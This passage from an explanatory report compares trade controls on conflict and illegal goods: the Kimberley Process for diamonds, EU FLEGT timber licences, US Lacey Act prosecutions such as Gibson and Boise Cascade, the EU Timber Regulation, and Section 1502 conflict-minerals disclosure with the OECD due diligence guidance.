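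Officials in Antwerp must ask for the certificate, and the core document encourages them to check the seals, open the container and compare the stones with the paperwork. They must then send Freetown a confirmation that includes the certificate number and the weight. If Freetown certified 1,000 carats and Antwerp confirms 1,400, somebody has added stones on the way or altered the certificate. If a shipment does not arrive before its certificate expires, Antwerp's officials are supposed to ask Freetown about it. Countries along the route need not check the certificate if the container leaves unopened.

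Both governments then include the shipment in their published statistics, along with the number of certificates they issued or received. With these statistics, anyone can repeat the test that the Central African Republic's figures for 2000 failed. The test is weak where people dig by hand, because officials may have no better measure of production than the exports themselves.

After import, the industry regulates itself through a "system of warranties". Each seller states on the invoice that the diamonds are conflict-free, based on personal knowledge or a written guarantee from the supplier.

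Every check after Freetown compares the shipment with its certificate. If the exporter lied about where the stones came from and the official in Freetown believed him, the shipment will still match its certificate when inspectors check it in Antwerp.

### Why nearly every trading state joined

Because Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another, each country that joined gave the others a stronger reason to join. A mining country outside the scheme could not legally sell its rough stones to India's cutters or Antwerp's dealers, and a cutting country outside it could not buy any from Participants. All the major African exporters took part from the start. Several Participants obtained a waiver from the World Trade Organization in 2003 because a ban on trade with outsiders might have broken its rules. An outsider could still polish its stones at home and export them without a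 certificate, but few mining countries have a large enough cutting industry.

The same rule makes suspension a serious penalty. The Republic of Congo, which lies across the river from the much larger Democratic Republic of the Congo, was exporting far more diamonds than its own deposits could plausibly produce. When a review mission visited, the government could not account for the difference, and in July 2004 the scheme's chair removed the country from the list of Participants. It was readmitted in 2007.

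This was volume reconciliation applied to a whole country, and it worked well. The reviewers only had to show that the export figures were impossible, without proving where any particular stone came from or that any rebel had profited from it. The excess stones had most likely crossed the river from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where diamond exports reached a record in 2006, according to the Kimberley Process. Better control in Brazzaville may have contributed to that record, but so may the end of the war in the DRC.

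### What happened to Central African diamonds

The Central African Republic was a much harder case. François Bozizé's rebels had already profited from diamonds when they seized the capital, Bangui, in 2003. The scheme suspended the country for two months and then readmitted it, according to *A blunt tool for a delicate task* (Beevor, 2024), a report for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. Because Bozizé was now president rather than a rebel leader, his troops' diamonds no longer counted as conflict diamonds under the Kimberley definition. New armed groups soon began to profit from mines in the north-east, but exports from the whole country continued.

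In March 2013 a rebel coalition called Séléka overthrew Bozizé, and in May the scheme suspended the country again. The country's diamond exports had been worth $62.1 million the previous year, according to Africa Confidential's *Diamonds fund rebels* (2014). The interim government's mines minister said the ban was "adding misery to misery".

People kept digging for diamonds, and traders found other ways to get them out of the country. The UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on the Central African Republic estimated in its *Final report* (2014) that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, since the suspension. In an interim report, the panel found that buying houses in Bangui were still officially purchasing and storing stones from every production area. Former Séléka fighters in the east taxed aircraft carrying diamonds and took security payments from diamond collectors.

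In May 2014, Belgian authorities seized 6,634 carats of diamonds that had travelled through Kinshasa and Dubai to Kardiam, the Antwerp branch of a Central African diamond company. The parcel had false certificates, according to Global Witness (2014), and the scheme's diamond experts thought it highly probable that the stones came from the Central African Republic. The parcel had passed through two Participants before the seizure.

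Neighbouring Cameroon offered an easier route because it could issue genuine certificates. Researchers from IMPACT, then called Partnership Africa Canada, followed Cameroonian traders who bought diamonds on the Central African side of the border and sold them to buying houses in eastern Cameroon. The traders declared the stones Cameroonian, and officials issued Kimberley certificates on that basis, according to a summary in Capital Markets in Africa. The researchers also reported corruption among the officials who were supposed to verify origin.

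From 2015 the Kimberley Process let parts of the Central African Republic export diamonds again, and it eventually approved eight districts in the south-west. To qualify, a district needed government control, no rebel interference, safe movement and a working system for tracing stones, according to *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* by IPIS, a Belgian research institute that belongs to the scheme's civil society coalition. In 2019 the scheme stopped requiring outside approval before each shipment, and reviewers checked the records afterwards instead.

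Legal trade barely recovered. In 2018 the country legally exported 11,526 carats, about 3 percent of the 2012 total, according to LandLinks, a USAID website. The US Geological Survey, using satellite images, estimated 2017 production at 330,000 carats, of which 164,000 came from the five zones then approved. If output was similar in 2018, even the approved zones sent only about 7 percent of their diamonds through legal channels. Production estimates are rough, and Verbruggen (2022), in *Illicit diamond flows CAR*, lists figures from 187,000 to 451,000 carats a year. Legal exports in 2018 were about 6 percent of even the lowest estimate.

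So the suspension failed to keep Central African diamonds off the market. Its effect on the rebels' income is less clear. IPIS judges that it did not stop conflict financing. Traders worried about the stones' reputation paid miners less, and many miners moved to gold, which had no comparable ban and became a growing source of money for armed groups. But lower diamond prices should also have reduced what rebels could collect from diamond miners, and without a ban Séléka commanders could have sold diamonds openly through Bangui. The available evidence does not show how much the rebels would have earned without the suspension.

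In November 2024 the scheme lifted the remaining restrictions. JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic* reported that most delegates stood and cheered, and that no diamonds now count as conflict diamonds under the scheme. A month earlier, the International Crisis Group had reported that rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas, especially near gold and diamond mines. The World Diamond Council argued that lifting the restrictions would give miners a legitimate route to market. The civil society coalition also endorsed the decision, but saw it as proof that the scheme's only tool had failed.

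Reopening has also made the statistics harder to use. A sharp rise in a country's exports would normally raise suspicion, but the Central African Republic's exports should now rise as smuggled stones return to legal channels. IPIS warns that foreign stones, including Russian ones, could go unnoticed in that increase.

### Governments reviewing governments

The scheme has no inspectors of its own. If there are credible signs that a Participant is seriously breaking the rules, the others may propose a review mission, but the government concerned must agree to the visit, the size of the team and what it may examine. Since 2003, Participants have also invited more routine visits by teams from governments, the industry and campaign groups. Under the core document, everyone involved should keep compliance matters strictly confidential, so outsiders often cannot find out what a team saw.

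The scheme announced a mission to the Central African Republic in 2019 but postponed it on security grounds. In early 2024 the chairman, from the United Arab Emirates, travelled there on his own initiative to show that a mission was feasible, and a South African-led team followed in September. According to IPIS, the plenary then paid little attention to UN and campaign group reports of insecurity in the mining areas. The chairman later told the UN General Assembly that Participants had unanimously lifted the restrictions "under enhanced vigilance", according to Zawya's *Kimberley Process Chair updates UN General Assembly*. IPIS could find only one condition, that the government report on its progress at the scheme's 2025 meetings.

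Peer reviewers who run a diamond office themselves know what to look for in another country's, and a government may admit to its peers a problem it would hide from an inspector. But every reviewer represents a government that issues certificates and will be reviewed in turn. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, a joint statement with other campaign groups, says that reviews have become rarer and shallower and that their recommendations get little follow-up.

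Decisions also need consensus, so one ally is enough to block action against a suspect government. In the Republic of Congo's case, a numerical discrepancy left the government with almost no defense, and the country was not a major producer. A case against Russia would have no such discrepancy to rely on, and Russia is a major producer. Choosing a chair has also become difficult. In 2024, Participants vetoed Belarus because of its links to Russia, and the United Arab Emirates stayed on because no other candidate had everyone's support, JCK reported. Israel then objected to Qatar, according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Finally Secures 2026 Chair*, before India took the post.

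The scheme had no permanent staff for most of its history. It launched a secretariat in 2024 and appointed a full-time executive secretary, but India was still asking for sustainable funding for the secretariat at the New Delhi plenary, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). The secretariat can chase late statistics and organise meetings, but it has no power to enter a mine or reject a certificate.

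### The claim that 99.8 percent of diamonds are conflict-free

Jewellers often tell customers that over 99 percent of diamonds are conflict-free, commonly giving the figure as 99.8 percent. On the Kimberley Process website, 99.8 percent is the share of world rough diamond production that the scheme's members account for. Member governments supply the production and trade figures themselves, and no one tests a sample of diamonds to find what share is conflict-free. Treating the membership figure as a conflict-free figure means assuming that whatever a Participant exports with a certificate is free of conflict, which is what the claim should prove. By May 2026, The Indian Express was reporting, with attribution to the scheme, that participants "actively prevent 99.8% of the worldwide trade".

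The scheme also says that conflict diamonds make up less than 0.1 percent of world production, according to its own and UN estimates. This is plausible under the official definition. In 2017 the parts of the Central African Republic outside the approved zones produced perhaps 166,000 carats, roughly 0.1 percent of a world output of about 150 million carats, and not all of those stones financed rebels. If the definition included violence by governments, Russia's output alone would make the claim false.

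The low percentage is also a poor measure of how well the controls work, because most of the world's diamonds come from large mines in countries such as Botswana, Canada and Russia, where no rebel group could get at them even without certificates. A better test is what happens to diamonds from places where rebels do operate. In the Central African Republic in 2018, over 90 percent of production probably left the country outside the legal system.

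### Did the scheme reduce fighting?

The conflict share of formal diamond sales would have fallen sharply even without the Kimberley Process, although Beevor notes that the industry often credits the scheme with cutting it from 4 percent to 1 percent. Angola and Sierra Leone, the two countries whose wars had made conflict diamonds notorious, were both at peace before the scheme began in January 2003. Sierra Leone's war ended in January 2002. Angolan troops killed the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi the following month, and his movement agreed to a ceasefire in April.

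*Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, by Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024), is the most careful attempt to isolate the scheme's effect. The economists divided Africa into 10,128 squares about 55 kilometres across and used geology and river maps to identify 689 where rivers could have carried diamonds from the rock that held them. People can dig these river diamonds by hand, which makes them useful to rebels. The economists used likely deposits instead of known mines because fighting affects where people mine. They recorded whether each square had at least one battle in each year from 1997 to 2013.

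Their method, difference-in-differences, compares two changes over time:

effect = (change in diamond squares) − (change in other squares).

This removes anything that affected all of Africa equally, as well as fixed differences between squares. From 1997 to 2000, 8.6 percent of the diamond squares had a battle in an average year, compared with 3.6 percent of the others. Compared with 2001, battles in diamond squares became 5.5 percentage points less likely in 2002–2005 relative to the other squares, a decline equal to more than half the 1997–2000 rate. This relative decline grew to between 6.5 and 7.2 points in later years. Squares suitable for river gold showed no such change, which suggests that the cause was specific to diamonds.

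Some of that fall clearly came from the two peace settlements. When Binzel and colleagues left out Angola and Sierra Leone, the effect for 2002–2005 was about half as large and only weakly significant. The estimates for the next two periods were firmer, at 4.0 and 4.5 points. The economists also count 2002 as the first year of treatment, because governments agreed that March to start issuing certificates early. Early certificates may have had some effect, but probably not much by the time of the Angolan ceasefire a few weeks later.

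Another test compared squares within the same country and year, so a national peace deal could not by itself produce the result. The effect was still 4.5 points in 2002–2005. This is good evidence, but peace deals could still explain some of the effect. If a war was concentrated around the diamond fields, any peace would reduce battles there more than elsewhere, whatever its cause. Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo also reached peace settlements in 2003, and both remained in the test that excluded Angola and Sierra Leone. Part of the later gap also comes from increased fighting in squares without diamonds. The data end in 2013, so they include only the start of the Central African war.

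Binzel and colleagues cite two earlier studies with different results. A 2016 paper by Heffernan compared diamond countries with statistically constructed counterparts and found less conflict. A 2017 study by Berman and colleagues found no substantial effect, but it dealt mainly with industrial mines, which are harder for rebels to exploit. Taken together, the evidence suggests some reduction in fighting, though probably much smaller than the headline figure of more than half.

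The scheme may also have helped by making diamonds taxable. Legal exports give a government revenue and a reason to keep order in its diamond fields. The Kimberley Process reports that Sierra Leone's legal exports have increased a hundredfold since the war ended in 2002. But they were tiny during the war, so much of the increase would have come with peace anyway.

### Digital certificates

At the New Delhi plenary on 30 November 2026, the United Arab Emirates presented its first digital Kimberley certificate for an actual shipment. It was issued through Verifico, a platform developed by the Dubai Multi Commodities Centre. A paper certificate was issued too, and remains compulsory. Officials in the receiving country can scan a code to confirm that the digital certificate is authentic and see who issued it and when, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). The Emirates plan to lead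 an international pilot in 2027. IANS reported that India wants digital certificates to spread gradually, voluntarily and at an affordable cost.

This makes forgery much harder, because a smuggler could print a convincing paper certificate but couldn't fake an entry in the issuing government's database. Checking is also quicker, which matters in places like Dubai, where traders handled 359.5 million carats of diamonds of all kinds in 2025.

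A digital certificate does not stop the issuer from making a false statement. If a Cameroonian official certifies stones from the Central African Republic as Cameroonian, the code will still scan correctly in Dubai because the certificate is genuine. Al Bayan reports that, after further development and testing, a digital identifier could link a shipment to independently verified data on its origin. That would address false certification, the more serious weakness, but somebody would still have to verify the origin near the mine, where the scheme's controls are weakest.

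### Timber licences that depend on audits

The EU tried to deal with unreliable issuers in its programme on Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT). A timber-exporting country signs an agreement with the EU and builds a national system for checking that its wood is legal. Once both sides accept that the system works, the country licenses each shipment, and EU customs refuse any timber products covered by the agreement that arrive without a licence. Indonesia issued the first licences in November 2016.

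A FLEGT licence, like a Kimberley certificate, is a numbered document for one shipment, but Indonesia requires far more checks before anyone can issue it. Accredited private firms audit logging companies, sawmills and exporters against a published list of Indonesian legal requirements, including harvest permits, forest fees and transport papers for logs, and then issue the licences. Indonesian campaign groups have a recognised right to monitor the process and lodge complaints, and an outside evaluator reports to a joint committee of Indonesian and EU officials. The system still has weak points, notably that companies pay the firms that audit them, but more people would have to miss or ignore a false licence than a false Kimberley certificate.

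The EU also has leverage that no single Participant has in the Kimberley Process. In early 2020 Indonesia's trade ministry issued a rule that would have let exporters ship wood without the legality document. The ministry withdrew the rule in May, before it took effect. If the rule had taken effect, EU customs could have turned back the unlicensed shipments without any other government's agreement.

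FLEGT was much less successful at attracting members. A country without an agreement could still sell timber to the EU, as long as importers did their own due diligence, so it had little reason to spend years building an audit system. More than a dozen countries entered negotiations, but for years only Indonesia issued licences. The main reward for joining was that EU buyers could treat licensed wood as legal without further checks. The EU Deforestation Regulation reduces that reward, because a licence will count as proof that wood is legal but not that it is deforestation-free. Indonesian law has allowed companies to clear some natural forest for plantations, so the EU can bar a shipment even if its licence is accurate.

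## Making the buyer liable: the Lacey Act and European timber law

An EU importer whose wood carries a valid Indonesian licence does not have to check whether the trees were legally cut. American law has no equivalent licence. Under the Lacey Act, the government can seize stolen wood even if the company that bought it has flawless papers, and prosecutors can also charge the company with a crime if it ignored signs that something was wrong.

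### A breach abroad, then a purchase

A Lacey Act trafficking offence has two steps. First, someone takes, possesses, transports or sells a plant in breach of an underlying law. Then someone imports, buys, sells or moves that plant. If a logger fells an ebony tree in a Madagascan park and a Tennessee company imports the wood, the company may have committed an American offence, even though the logger has not.

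Only breaches of certain foreign laws make timber illegal under the Lacey Act. Besides the breaches described earlier, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* also lists breaches of limits on exporting plants. Wood from a legally felled tree can therefore become illegal when it is exported, for instance if the country lets only finished products leave. General laws don't count, so a logging company that cheats on its income tax does not make its timber illegal.

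The breach of foreign law need not be a crime in the country where it happened, and no court there has to have ruled on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Lacey Act Offenses* (2025). The American buyer may have had no part in the breach. But in a criminal case, prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. For timber, that can mean proving where somebody cut a tree years ago, in a country whose forestry officials may have taken a bribe to approve the felling.

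### What the buyer knew

The punishment depends mainly on the buyer's state of mind. An importer of illegal wood faces these consequences:

| What the importer knew | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Knew that the wood was illegal | Felony, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 |
| Did not know, but would have known with due care | Misdemeanour, with up to one year in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, or a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation |
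| Could not have known, even with due care | No penalty, but the government can still take the wood |

The criminal fines in the table come from general federal sentencing law, which allows higher fines than the $20,000 and $10,000 still printed in the U.S. Code's *Penalties and sanctions*. For trade inside the United States, a felony also requires an actual or intended sale or purchase of wood worth more than $350. A buyer "knows" if they are aware that the wood is illegal in some way, and prosecutors don't have to show that the buyer could name the law.

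The Act does not define due care. The prudent-buyer standard comes from a 1981 Senate report, which says the standard applies differently to people with different knowledge and responsibility. A family buying a hardwood floor can usually rely on the shop, but a flooring company that buys from Chinese mills every month has to know which regions and species are risky. Companies have learned more about the standard from settlements than from the statute. The Forest Legality Initiative, which advises companies on timber law, points to the compliance plans that prosecutors agreed with Lumber Liquidators, a flooring retailer, and Young Living, a seller of essential oils.

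Forfeiture, the third row of the table, differs because it targets the wood. The government only has to show that the wood is more likely than not illegal. Federal law normally protects innocent owners from forfeiture, but not when the property is illegal to possess. In a case about 144,774 pounds of frozen king crab, a federal appeals court held that crab taken in violation of Russian law was illegal to possess, so the importer's innocence made no difference. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear which goods could still qualify for the innocent-owner defence. The ordinary rule for stolen cars is similar, in that an honest buyer isn't punished but has to give the car back.

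Prosecutors have five years to bring a Lacey Act charge. In the 1990s, a federal trial court held that the five years ran from the first time a hunter moved an illegally shot bear across a state line, even though he moved it again later. No other court has addressed the question. If that court was right, a dealer could import illegal hardwood, which keeps well enough to make waiting practical, and sell it after five years without risking a Lacey Act prosecution.

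### The import declaration

No official has to approve the importer's declaration. An importer who does not know which of several species a factory used, or in which country the wood was harvested, may list all the possibilities. Importers need not declare pallets and crates that only carry other goods.

Knowingly making a false import declaration is a separate offence, even if the timber is legal. It can bring up to five years in prison, while an honest mistake carries a penalty of at most $250.

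Enforcement of the declaration began in April 2009 and widened product by product. APHIS received about 1.5 million declarations in fiscal year 2023, about 2.7 million in 2024, and about 32.2 million in 2025. The seventh phase began on 1 December 2024. The phases apply only to the declaration, while the ban on illegal wood has applied since May 2008, so a company could break the law by trading a product made from illegal wood years before anyone had to declare it.

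### What happens when no certificate protects the buyer

The guide *U.S. Lacey Act* describes the Act as "fact-based" and not "document-based", meaning that a certificate cannot make illegally harvested wood legal. Certificates are still useful as evidence. If the wood turns out to be illegal, a buyer who checked a credible certificate and had no reason to doubt it has probably used due care, and so would lose the wood but avoid punishment.

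Under the Lacey Act, a buyer can lose the whole shipment if the papers are false, so it has a reason to visit the sawmill or ask why the price is so low. Where valid papers are enough to get goods through customs, an unscrupulous buyer and a dishonest seller both want papers that will pass inspection, and neither gains anything by checking whether they are true.

The same rule has two drawbacks. The cheapest way to avoid illegal wood may be to stop buying from a whole country, which also hurts its honest loggers. The rule also gives managers a reason not to investigate suppliers, because if an employee finds evidence of illegal logging, the company's next purchase can be a felony rather than an accident. The due care standard is meant to counter this, since failing to look can itself be an offence, but the penalty is lighter than for buying knowingly.

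### Gibson Guitar

The case against Gibson Guitar concerned ebony from Madagascar, which banned the harvest of ebony and the export of unfinished ebony in 2006. Gibson bought Madagascan ebony through a supplier as fingerboard blanks, the sawn strips that become the playing surface of a guitar's neck. In June 2008 a Gibson employee joined a trip to Madagascar organised by a non-profit group. The organisers told participants that blanks counted as unfinished and were therefore illegal to export. At the premises of the exporter that served Gibson's supplier, the participants learned that the wood there was under seizure.

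The employee told his superiors, but Gibson kept ordering without investigating further and received four more shipments between October 2008 and September 2009, according to the Justice Department's *Gibson Guitar Corp. Agrees to Resolve Investigation into Lacey Act Violations*. In August 2012 Gibson accepted responsibility, and the government agreed not to prosecute if the company kept to the terms. Gibson paid a $300,000 penalty and $50,000 to a conservation foundation, and gave up its claim to the seized wood, which included Madagascan ebony invoiced at $261,844. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, put the total cost at $600,000 in *Gibson Guitars is held accountable*.

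The investigation also covered ebony and rosewood from India, but that part of the case was much weaker. The settlement acknowledged that it was unclear how Indian trade rules classified fingerboard blanks, and the government agreed not to act against Gibson's future orders from India until India clarified the classification.

### Lumber Liquidators

Lumber Liquidators sold flooring that Chinese factories had made partly from oak cut illegally in the Russian Far East. Its employees knew the region had a bad reputation. According to the Justice Department's *Lumber Liquidators Inc. Sentenced for Illegal Importation of Hardwood*, the company identified "red flags" between 2010 and 2013, such as suppliers who could not document a legal harvest or gave false information, but did very little about them. It increased its purchases from Chinese factories that used timber from the region.

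In 2013 the company imported Russian oak under a logging permit that others had already reused many times. Its imports alone were more than nine times the Mongolian oak harvest the permit allowed. It could have detected the excess through volume reconciliation, by comparing only the permit and its own purchase records. It also declared Mongolian oak as Welsh oak, and merpauh from Myanmar as Indonesian mahogany.

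The company pleaded guilty in October 2015 to one felony count of importing goods through false statements and four Lacey Act misdemeanours. Its sentence, in early 2016, was $13.15 million in payments ($7.8 million in fines, about $4.1 million in forfeitures and $1.23 million for conservation projects) and five years of probation with independent audits. The department called this the largest penalty for timber trafficking under the Act.

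### The plywood cases

The defendants in the next large case wanted to avoid import duties. After April 2017, the US charged duties of more than 200 percent on hardwood plywood made in China. Noel and Kelsy Quintana, a married couple in Florida, had been importing Chinese plywood and declaring almost all of it as Chinese. After the duties rose, they declared other countries or species that were exempt.

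The couple imported hundreds of shipments between 2016 and 2020 through seven companies registered in the names of friends and relatives. In July 2018 they declared the contents of three containers as Russian-made, although the containers had been loaded in Qingdao and had sailed to Florida through the Panama Canal without stopping in Russia. After officials stopped a similar shipment, the couple sent plywood to Malaysia and had it moved into new containers there. When they learned they might be prosecuted, they fled to Panama and then to Montenegro.

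In February 2024 a federal judge sentenced each of them to 57 months in prison and ordered them to forfeit $42.4 million, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Conspirators Sentenced to Nearly Five Years in Prison Each*. They also had to pay $1.6 million for storing the seized wood, because they had refused to abandon it. Dawson writes in *A Florida Couple is Successfully Prosecuted for Lacey Act Violations* that the declarations supplied the pattern of evidence. Each false form might have passed as a mistake, but together they showed a supplier's country changing just as the duties rose.

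Prosecutors then charged a customer, the large wood products company Boise Cascade, which had bought more than $30 million of hardwood plywood from the Quintanas' business, Horizon Plywood, between 2018 and 2021. Federal agents searched Horizon's warehouse in January 2021. Boise Cascade knew about the search but placed at least ten new orders over the next two weeks. In April 2026 it pleaded guilty to a felony under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *Boise Cascade Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced for Violating the Lacey Act*. Prosecutors relied partly on wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already suspects. Boise Cascade called the case a "legacy matter" involving a former supplier, in a statement carried by KIVI's *DOJ fines Boise Cascade $6.3M for buying Chinese plywood, shirking Tariffs*.

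Boise Cascade was convicted even though it had not imported the wood, which shows that the Act reaches companies further down the chain. But neither plywood case depended on proof that anyone had felled a tree illegally. The underlying offences were smuggling and false declarations, and the main loss was to the US Treasury. These offences are easier to prove than a crime in a foreign forest, so prosecutors may bring more such cases. The law firm article on Mondaq describes the Boise Cascade case as part of the work of a Trade Fraud Task Force, which the government launched in August 2025 to pursue importers.

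### How often the government brings a case

Cases about foreign logging laws are rare. The Forest Legality Initiative counted at least four concerning timber or other plants by March 2022, nearly 14 years after the amendments took effect. A World Resources Institute article describes a domestic case, in which a Washington state mill and its owner faced charges in 2015 over bigleaf maple stolen from a national forest. APHIS said two major criminal prosecutions that its staff supported were rare for the programme. TRAC, which compiles federal court records, shows 71 convictions in fiscal 2026 under the section containing the main offences, but that section covers fish and wildlife as well as plants.

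With so few cases, the size of the penalty matters a great deal. Boise Cascade's fine of $6.38 million was twice its gross profit from the illegal plywood. If a company keeps its profit and is fined twice that amount when caught, it comes out ahead on average unless it is caught more than half the time. If the chance of being caught is one in fifty, a $50,000 profit carries an expected fine of only $2,000. Legal costs and bad publicity add to this, and prison is a much stronger threat to individuals like the Quintanas. But at the current rate of prosecution, the financial risk alone would not deter many companies.

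### The European approach

Most of the EU Timber Regulation's practical force came from its due diligence duty rather than its ban on illegal timber. The first seller in the EU had to collect information on the species, quantity, supplier and country of harvest, assess the risk that the wood was illegal, and reduce that risk unless it was negligible. It could do this by asking for more documents or paying for an independent check. Certificates could count as evidence in this assessment but, unlike FLEGT licences and permits for endangered species, were not enough to establish that the wood was legal.

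A European official could therefore penalise an importer for failing to investigate, without proving that anyone had broken the law in the forest. Sweden's forest agency used this power against Almträ Nordic, an importer of teak from Myanmar. In 2016 a Swedish court agreed that a document from Myanmar's timber trade was not enough, because it did not let the importer establish who had cut the trees and where. An American prosecutor would have needed evidence that that particular timber was illegal.

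The drawback was that due diligence could become mere paperwork. An importer with complete files and a plausible risk assessment was fairly safe, even if the wood was stolen. A European counterpart of Boise Cascade would only have had to record whom it bought from and sold to. The regulation also didn't cover chairs or musical instruments, so a company could import a finished guitar without any due diligence on the wood.

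Each member state chose its own inspectors and penalties, but timber could move freely through the single market once it had entered, so an importer could benefit from choosing a port in a country that rarely checked. In 2017 the European Commission began legal proceedings against Belgium because Belgian authorities had made so few checks. The Commission's 2021 evaluation found that the number and quality of checks varied widely between countries. It concluded that the regulation had improved forest governance but had not met its aims of curbing illegal logging and reducing the EU's consumption of illegal timber.

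A national authority can also conduct many checks without learning much. Inspecting a domestic forest owner usually takes one visit and a look at a felling permit, while checking imported plywood means tracing the wood through a factory back to logs from several countries. If each counts as one check, a high total can include few checks on the imports that caused the concern.

### Did the illegal wood disappear?

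Nobody can count illegal logs at the border, so the best evidence on the American law is indirect and comes from trade statistics. The US Forest Service economist Jeffrey Prestemon tested whether imports of lumber and hardwood plywood changed after the 2008 amendments, controlling for other factors including the economic downturn, exchange rates, China's growth, and policies in the countries suspected of exporting illegal wood. Prices of imports from those countries rose after the amendments, and quantities fell.

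The amendments took effect just before the worst of the financial crisis. A collapse in American house-building would have reduced the quantity of imported wood, but it should also have lowered the price. Prices rose while quantities fell, which suggests that supply became more restricted, as one would expect if importers started refusing some wood. Part of the price rise could still reflect a switch to better grades of wood.

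The result does not show how much illegal logging stopped. Some of the missing imports were probably legal wood from countries that American buyers now avoided. Some of the illegal wood may have gone to other buyers. Prestemon studied lumber and plywood, so he would have missed any illegal wood that reached the United States as flooring or furniture made in a third country, as Lumber Liquidators' Russian oak did.

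A ban can lose much of its effect if sellers divert the timber to other buyers. Suppose loggers in one country sell 100 truckloads of illegal timber a year, 20 of them to the United States. If the United States stops buying and Chinese mills take 15 of the 20 at a slightly lower price, illegal logging falls by only 5 truckloads. The ban reduces logging more if there are few other buyers or they already have all the wood they want, and if loggers earn so little on each tree that a small fall in price makes them stop.

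Prices in unregulated markets could help distinguish these cases. If illegal wood is moving to those markets, its price there should fall as the supply increases. If less of it is being cut, the price should rise or stay about the same. A researcher would have to allow for China's growing demand, which could hide a fall in price.

More countries have since adopted timber laws, which leaves fewer markets for illegal wood. Australia banned illegal timber imports in 2012. China, the largest importer of logs, revised its forest law in 2019 to forbid companies from buying or processing timber they clearly know to be illegal. That standard is much weaker than due care, because a mill that doesn't ask where its timber came from avoids liability. It is also uncertain whether the ban covers trees felled abroad.

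### Can an importer know every forest law?

Critics of the 2008 amendments object that Congress made American companies answerable for foreign laws, in languages they may not read. A country's forest rules can be spread across statutes, decrees and local permits, which can contradict each other. The Congressional Research Service also recorded complaints that the declaration was cumbersome and sometimes impossible to complete. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that full compliance remains difficult when wood passes through several manufacturers before final assembly, and that companies in Russia or China may have reasons to hide its origin.

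The raids on Gibson drew public attention to these complaints, and members of Congress introduced bills in response. One, from October 2011, would have let innocent owners contest forfeiture. Another would have removed every reference to foreign law from the Act and ended criminal prosecutions under it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither bill became law.

Defenders of the Act reply that it requires reasonable care, which is much less than complete knowledge. A felony requires actual knowledge that the wood is illegal, and the companies in the main cases had been warned. A Gibson employee had explained the Madagascan ban to his superiors, and Lumber Liquidators had itself recorded red flags. A company that profits from buying in a country can also be expected to pay a local lawyer to explain that country's rules, as it would before building a factory there. This cost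 is harder on a small importer, because advice on a country's forest law costs about the same for one container as for a thousand.

This answers the complaint about punishment better than the complaint about forfeiture. A careful importer can avoid prosecution but still lose a shipment because of a breach that no reasonable inquiry would have found. But if honest buyers could keep illegal wood, a smuggler could prevent its seizure by quickly selling it to someone who knew nothing. Importers can partly protect themselves by contract, for example by requiring the supplier to refund the purchase price if officials seize the wood, though that promise is worth little if the supplier is a shell company.

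## Asking firms to trace and disclose: conflict minerals

Section 1502 requires companies to investigate their suppliers and publish what they find. It doesn't ban metal from rebel-held mines in the Congo or let officials seize it, so an American company that buys such metal doesn't face the risks a timber importer does. Congress hoped that customers and investors would act on the disclosures. GAO reports that, according to the SEC, lawmakers expected armed groups to face pressure to end the conflict once they earned less from minerals.

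For disclosure to reduce fighting, companies have to find out where their metal came from, buyers have to react to what the companies publish, armed groups have to lose money as a result, and groups with less money have to fight less.

### The OECD's five steps

The SEC's rule tells companies to follow a recognised framework for due diligence, and the EU regulation has one built into it. Both draw on guidance that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy countries, issued in 2011. The guidance itself is voluntary. A company that follows it should:

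1. adopt a policy on minerals from conflict areas, put a manager in charge of it, and collect records of where its minerals come from;
2. look for risks in the supply chain, such as an armed group taxing a mine;
3. act on those risks, by pressing the supplier to change or by ceasing to buy;
4. have independent auditors check the due diligence of the smelters and refiners in the chain;
5. publish a report on its due diligence every year.

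Suppose a tin smelter in Malaysia buys ore from a trader in eastern Congo. It asks the trader for the name of the mine, the weight of each load and the taxes paid along the way, and learns that a militia charges a fee on the road from the mine. Under the guidance, the smelter should stop buying at once because the fee supports an armed group. If the problem were a bribe to an official, the smelter could keep buying for a while and press the trader to fix it.

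Under the guidance, miners, traders and smelters should trace the ore back to the mine. Manufacturers should find out which smelters their metal came from and judge whether those smelters traced their ore properly.

### The American rule

The SEC's rule has three steps. A company first decides whether it makes, or pays someone else to make, a product that needs tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. There is no minimum quantity, so the tin solder on a circuit board counts.

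If the product needs any of these metals, the company makes a reasonable country-of-origin inquiry, which usually means sending questions to its suppliers. If it then has no reason to believe the metal came from the DRC or the nine countries around it, or if the metal came from scrap, it files a short form and has no further steps to take.

Otherwise the company carries out due diligence on the metal's source and chain of custody, including whether the trade benefited armed groups, and files a longer report.

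After the court ruling on the "conflict free" labels, the SEC's staff weakened the third step. In April 2017 they said they would not recommend action against a company that left its due diligence out of its filing. This guidance does not bind the SEC itself, and staff described it to GAO as temporary. In June 2024 the SEC's review of the rule was still on its long-term agenda, so the SEC was unlikely to act within a year. GAO's duty to report on the rule ended in October 2024, so Congress no longer gets a regular count of how companies respond to it.

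### The European rule

The EU regulation turns the OECD's five steps into law for importers of the ores and metals. An importer must keep records of its suppliers and the country of origin. For ore from a conflict-affected or high-risk area, it must also record the mine, the places where traders combined or processed the ore, and the taxes paid. It must assess the risks and respond to them, hire an outside auditor, pass what it learns to its customers, and report publicly each year. An importer of metal can skip the audit if it shows that every smelter in its supply chain already meets the standard.

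These duties apply to gold importers who bring in at least 100 kilograms a year. Lawmakers set the thresholds to cover at least 95 percent of the imported volume of each mineral and metal. National authorities check importers after the fact and order any that break the rules to put things right, but the regulation does not provide for fines.

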